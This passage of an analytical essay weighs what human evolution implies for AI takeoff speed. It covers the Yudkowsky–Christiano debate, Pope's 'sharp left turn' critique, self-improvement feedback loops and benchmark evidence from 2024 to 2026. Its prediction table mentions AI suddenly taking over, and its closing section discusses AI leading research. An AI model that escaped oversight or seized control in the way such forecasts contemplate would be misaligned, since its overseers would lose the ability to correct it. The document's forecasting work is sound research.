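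He also argues that better algorithms increased the benefit of having a larger brain. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would shrink the brain and save the energy. Hominin brains grew instead, so each additional piece of brain tissue must have become more useful. If AI works the same way, a better design will also increase the benefit of adding computing power. But a richer diet could have supplied the energy for larger brains without any improvement in algorithms, so brain growth is only moderate evidence for his argument.

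The argument works only if the change was small and the time was short, and both are hard to judge. A trait that gained only 0.0001 SD per generation would have moved 35 SD over the about 350,000 generations since the split. The information limits described earlier are too far apart to show how much the design could have changed.

The version of the argument based on size alone has already had several rough tests. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold each year. Human brains are 3.5 times the size of chimpanzee brains, and at that rate training computing grows by the same factor in about ten months. No such increase has produced a gain comparable to the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans, though AI systems may not yet have the kind of design that benefits most from extra size.

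### What selection was rewarding

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. A chimpanzee that passes on knowledge slightly better may have no more offspring than its neighbours, even if the whole group would eventually benefit. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore have failed to spread. Once such skills began to help individuals reproduce, selection could improve them quickly.

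Suppose selection can improve toolmaking by 0.01 SD per generation, but only when better tools lead to more offspring. If better tools make no difference for 349,000 generations and then help for 1,000, toolmaking will rise by 10 SD in the last 0.3% of the time. A breeder who had selected for toolmaking from the beginning would have seen steady progress. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the breeder because they select for usefulness throughout.

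He also argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already change the world a great deal. He predicted that world output would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The economy would grow by about 19% a year for some time before it grew by 100% in a year.

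When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers select for general ability. But he thought Christiano had missed what the human case shows about possible minds. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concluded that some small change must bring a very wide range of abilities at once, whatever selection was rewarding, and that AI developers may find it too.

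This is a good answer to anyone who denies that such changes exist. It does not show that developers will make them in one leap, because there may be many useful intermediate designs. Yudkowsky doubts that there are. *Homo erectus* gives him some support, since it had about two-thirds of our brain volume but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. But *Homo erectus* wasn't selected for its effect on the world either, so Christiano's reply applies here too.

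Yudkowsky also asked for examples of near-complete technologies that had a tenth of the final version's impact. He couldn't think of a company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, or a forerunner of Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions. These markets tend to have one dominant winner, so a small advantage in quality can lead to a huge advantage in sales. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is a better example because it broke the trend in Go programs' performance with few new ideas, though it also ran on far more computing power than earlier programs.

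### Whether developers could miss simple improvements

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in 2020 that Christiano's reply holds only if human progress would have been much less abrupt had evolution selected for culture all along, and if developers will keep finding whatever simple changes make AI much more useful. Ngo gave the claim about evolution a probability of 50% and the claim about developers 30%, and called both figures very rough.

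Animals may lack advanced culture because it is of little use until they can copy one another accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through an average of nine learners before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 19, and at 99% through 99. A steady improvement in accuracy could therefore cause a sudden increase in accumulated knowledge, even if selection for culture stayed constant. One reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so the number of skills a group can preserve may rise gradually.

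Another possibility is that culture would have been useful but individual selection could not easily produce it. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners need some protection against lies. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best, and Ngo thought it the most likely, at 45%. He gave 40% to the idea that culture is useful only once other abilities are in place, and 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve quickly without earlier general abilities. Either of the last two would allow jumps in AI ability even if developers always selected for the right thing.

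Developers can also overlook good ideas for years. Many AI researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised their limitations in *Perceptrons* (1969). Such delays matter more if ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects. An idea that improves performance tenfold adds 9 points to a system that scores 1, but 900 points if more computing power has raised the score to 100 before anyone thinks of the idea. If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth will keep performance rising between discoveries.

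Ngo's best objection is that developers cannot always select for the abilities they want. They may train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow. Those broader abilities would be by-products of training, as technology was a by-product of our ancestors' evolution, and by-products can appear suddenly.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano. He wrote that simple changes that greatly improve culture must exist, because humans evolved, but that the dispute is about whether developers would fail to find them. He compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then learns abstract algebra unusually fast. The student's algebra improves abruptly only because the student had been practising something else. Shah expected that monkeys bred for progress towards civilisation would improve fairly smoothly, whereas Ngo leaned slightly towards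 the opposite view.

Another commenter multiplied Ngo's probabilities. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, so Christiano's reply has an 85% chance of failing. Ngo answered that he had moved only slightly towards abrupt growth, because each further layer of argument leaves out more of what matters. He was right not to treat 85% as the probability of abrupt growth, because the chimpanzee argument faces other objections even if Christiano's reply fails.

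In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling until he considered the details. He had come to think that the jump in human ability was partly due to a sharp cultural shift that would not occur when developers train AI.

### Learning lost at each death

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) develops this objection in detail. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden, general rise in AI ability that safety methods fail to keep up with. Quintin Pope thinks the human version happened specifically because humans began teaching what they had learned to the next generation. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and only small changes in their genes carry over.

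By Pope's figures, a brain that adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives as culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This ratio is very rough, because it treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. But even if it is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would still advance about 100 times as fast.

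AI training has no comparable bottleneck, because gradient descent keeps what the model learned in earlier steps. Developers also put most of their computing into one large model instead of millions of short-lived small ones. They do train many models from scratch, but preserving all the earlier work would help only a little. If each model uses five times as much computing as the last, all the earlier models together used a quarter as much as the newest one (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on).

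A comparison of apes and children supports the emphasis on culture. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but they did far better at learning from others and communicating. However, children of that age have years of mental development ahead, and adults would surely beat chimpanzees at the first group of tasks too.

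Pope's critics doubt that culture explains so much. Young chimpanzees also learn useful things from their elders, so culture did not begin with humans. Something else must explain why only human culture grew so far, and individual reasoning is an obvious candidate. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. General reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have developed together in humans, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

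Today's AI systems also lose knowledge, somewhat as people's knowledge is lost when they die. When a model works out how to solve a problem during a conversation, its parameters usually don't change, so the solution is lost unless someone saves it. If a million copies each learned something useful every day and could pool it reliably, ability might rise faster than it does now. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued similarly in 2025 that people can keep discovering and building up knowledge without a teacher, and that AI systems might improve rapidly once they could too. But AI systems already start with most of humanity's written knowledge, so being able to keep and share what they learn should make less difference to them than it did to our ancestors.

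### Thresholds and feedback

A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. If crossing that threshold explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, AI cannot gain as much by crossing it again. Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013 and doubted that humans had already passed every important threshold. People cannot copy skills directly into one another's brains, add brain tissue at will or rewrite their own mental procedures, and each of these abilities might bring further large gains.

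He admitted that the first small step might still matter most. If 100 million people share nothing, each discovery is lost when the person who made it dies. If they begin to share 1% of what they learn, knowledge can build up without limit, and going from 1% to 99% may add less benefit than the first 1% did. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the history of past gains cannot show which thresholds remain.

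AI could also have a feedback loop that human evolution lacked, because AI systems can help design better AI. Suppose an improvement of one unit enables a further improvement of k units, which enables another k² units, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 1,000 if k is 0.999, and it has no limit if k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky compares this with the first nuclear reactor, where a gradual change in k completely changed the result. In the reactor, k was the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced. Slowly withdrawing a control rod raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron count began doubling every two minutes.

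But the abruptness also depends on how long each round takes. If k is 1.001, the improvements need 693 rounds to double in size. That takes minutes if a round takes a second, but almost 350 years if it takes six months. We can't infer k or the length of a round from human evolution, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains.

Pope agrees that such feedback could cause a fast takeoff, either through AI systems that do most AI research or through AI systems that gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than the existing one. In both cases, researchers can also test safety methods along the way.

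### How much searching evolution did

Researchers have also used evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to produce intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when AI would transform the world. She used six biological comparisons, or "anchors". The evolution anchor was the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. If 10²¹ animals are alive at a time, most of them as simple as small worms, and each nervous system performs 10,000 operations a second, together they perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10⁴¹ over about a billion years.

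This was the highest of her six anchors, and she gave it a weight of only 10%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the evolution anchor is about 5 × 10¹⁵ times larger. Even if the computation used in training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, it would take about 24 years to reach the anchor.

Developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems with far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, so the evolution anchor is now mainly of historical interest. Evolution's search may still have been hard, because language models learn from text by people whose brains evolution had already produced. 10⁴¹ was also never a safe upper limit, since evolution may have been lucky and the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

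### Luck and observation

If evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, it seems that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Yudkowsky gives the example of freely rotating wheels, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are useless. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and build it directly. He concludes that anything evolution has produced should be easier for engineers to produce, although evolution started much earlier.

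Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned part of this reasoning in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a hundred if it is easy to evolve, and on one in a trillion if it is hard. A large enough universe will contain observers in either case, and all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. The fact that humans evolved may therefore be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

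Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, so the fact that humans evolved favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by ten billion to one. Under a rival view, the fact that humans evolved doesn't favour either hypothesis.

Evidence from other animals avoids some of this difficulty. Humans would still exist even if crows and octopuses had stayed simple, so these animals' problem-solving is better evidence that selection can readily produce such abilities. The four separate origins of high general intelligence that Reader and colleagues found in primates are evidence of the same kind. But these cases show only that the later stages of evolving intelligence were easy for animals that already had complex cells and neurons.

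### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that human intelligence took about as long to evolve as the Earth stays habitable. The two periods have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took that long. He proposed that it typically takes far longer, and that the Earth was one of the rare planets where it appeared in time. In this model, evolution had to get through a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable.

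Yudkowsky, in his summary of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, compares this to people who have five hours to pick five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Very few people will open all five in time. Those who do will have spent about 50 minutes on each lock on average, whether it was a ten-hour or a hundred-hour lock, and will have about 50 minutes left over. The chance of opening a very hard lock is low but nearly the same in every minute, so making it harder reduces the number of people who succeed but barely changes how long the successful ones spend on it.

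The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years, or 5.5 billion in total. With five hard steps, the average gap would be around 900 million years. The chance that a particular gap is as short as the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 5 × 6/5,500, or 0.5%. The change from an ape's mind to a human one was therefore probably not a hard step. Yudkowsky thinks the whole path from mouse-like ancestors to humans probably wasn't one either, which would mean that any extraordinary luck came earlier.

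In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills and colleagues argue that no step need have been improbable. Animals, for example, could not evolve until the atmosphere contained enough oxygen, and may have followed fairly predictably once it did. Innovations that seem to have evolved only once may have evolved several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the first arrivals. On this view, humans appeared roughly when conditions first allowed it, which would explain Carter's coincidence without luck.

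If Mills and colleagues are right, human evolution is stronger evidence that intelligence is easy to find. It still would not show how abruptly AI will improve, since easy progress can be steady or sudden. The hard-steps model and its critics also describe obstacles for evolution, which may differ from those engineers face. Engineers have built machines with many specialised parts, the equivalent of a supposed hard step, but have not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself.

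### Predictions and the record since 2024

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about much of what was likely to happen before the most powerful AI systems arrive, which makes their views hard to test. Their clearest differences are these:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Stays near its usual trend until AI suddenly takes over |
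| AI just short of the most powerful kind | Already transforms the economy | May have little effect outside the laboratory |
| AI that is mediocre at improving itself | Comes before AI that is great at it | May precede AI that is great at it by a month or less |
| Gold-medal score in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8% likely | At least 16% likely |

The only numerical test of Yudkowsky's and Christiano's predictions so far is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so anyone who had given their views equal weight should have raised the weight on Yudkowsky's from a half to at least two-thirds. But DeepMind's systems had missed gold by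 one point the year before, so the result supports Yudkowsky's expectation of fast progress more than his expectation of sudden jumps.

World output tells us nothing yet. It has continued to grow by about 3% a year, which both men would expect at this stage.

The combined benchmark scores fit Christiano's view slightly better. Scores on Epoch AI's index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024 and have risen fairly steadily since. Developers have found important new methods in that time, such as training models to reason at length, and these sped up progress without producing a leap. Yudkowsky can answthat AI has not yet reached the design that would produce one. If his view implied that the leap was equally likely in any of the 20 years from 2024, two years without a leap would lower the probability that he is right only from 50% to about 47%.

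Jumps on single benchmarks are poor evidence for either side. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026. By September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under standard conditions. In Epoch AI's formula, a 7-point gain in ability is enough to produce this jump if the benchmark's slope, α, is around 0.8, and 7 points is about half a year's normal progress. Smooth growth in ability can therefore look abrupt on a test that few systems can pass at first.

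The time evolution took to reach each stage of intelligence is a poor guide to how long AI developers will take, because AI has gained its abilities in a different order. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the human level, since evolution covered the last stretch so much faster. But AI never passed through a *Homo erectus* stage. It learned to write essays and solve Olympiad problems before robots could match an ape's skill at climbing or handling objects.

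AI's growing role in AI research is more informative, because both Yudkowsky and Pope regard it as a possible cause of fast takeoff. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude models were leading 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Epoch AI's index has not sped up over the same months, but new research methods can take months to affect released models. If AI's share of the work kept rising while the index stayed on trend, it would suggest that k is low or the rounds are slow. A sustained acceleration without a matching increase in computing power or staff would suggest the opposite.
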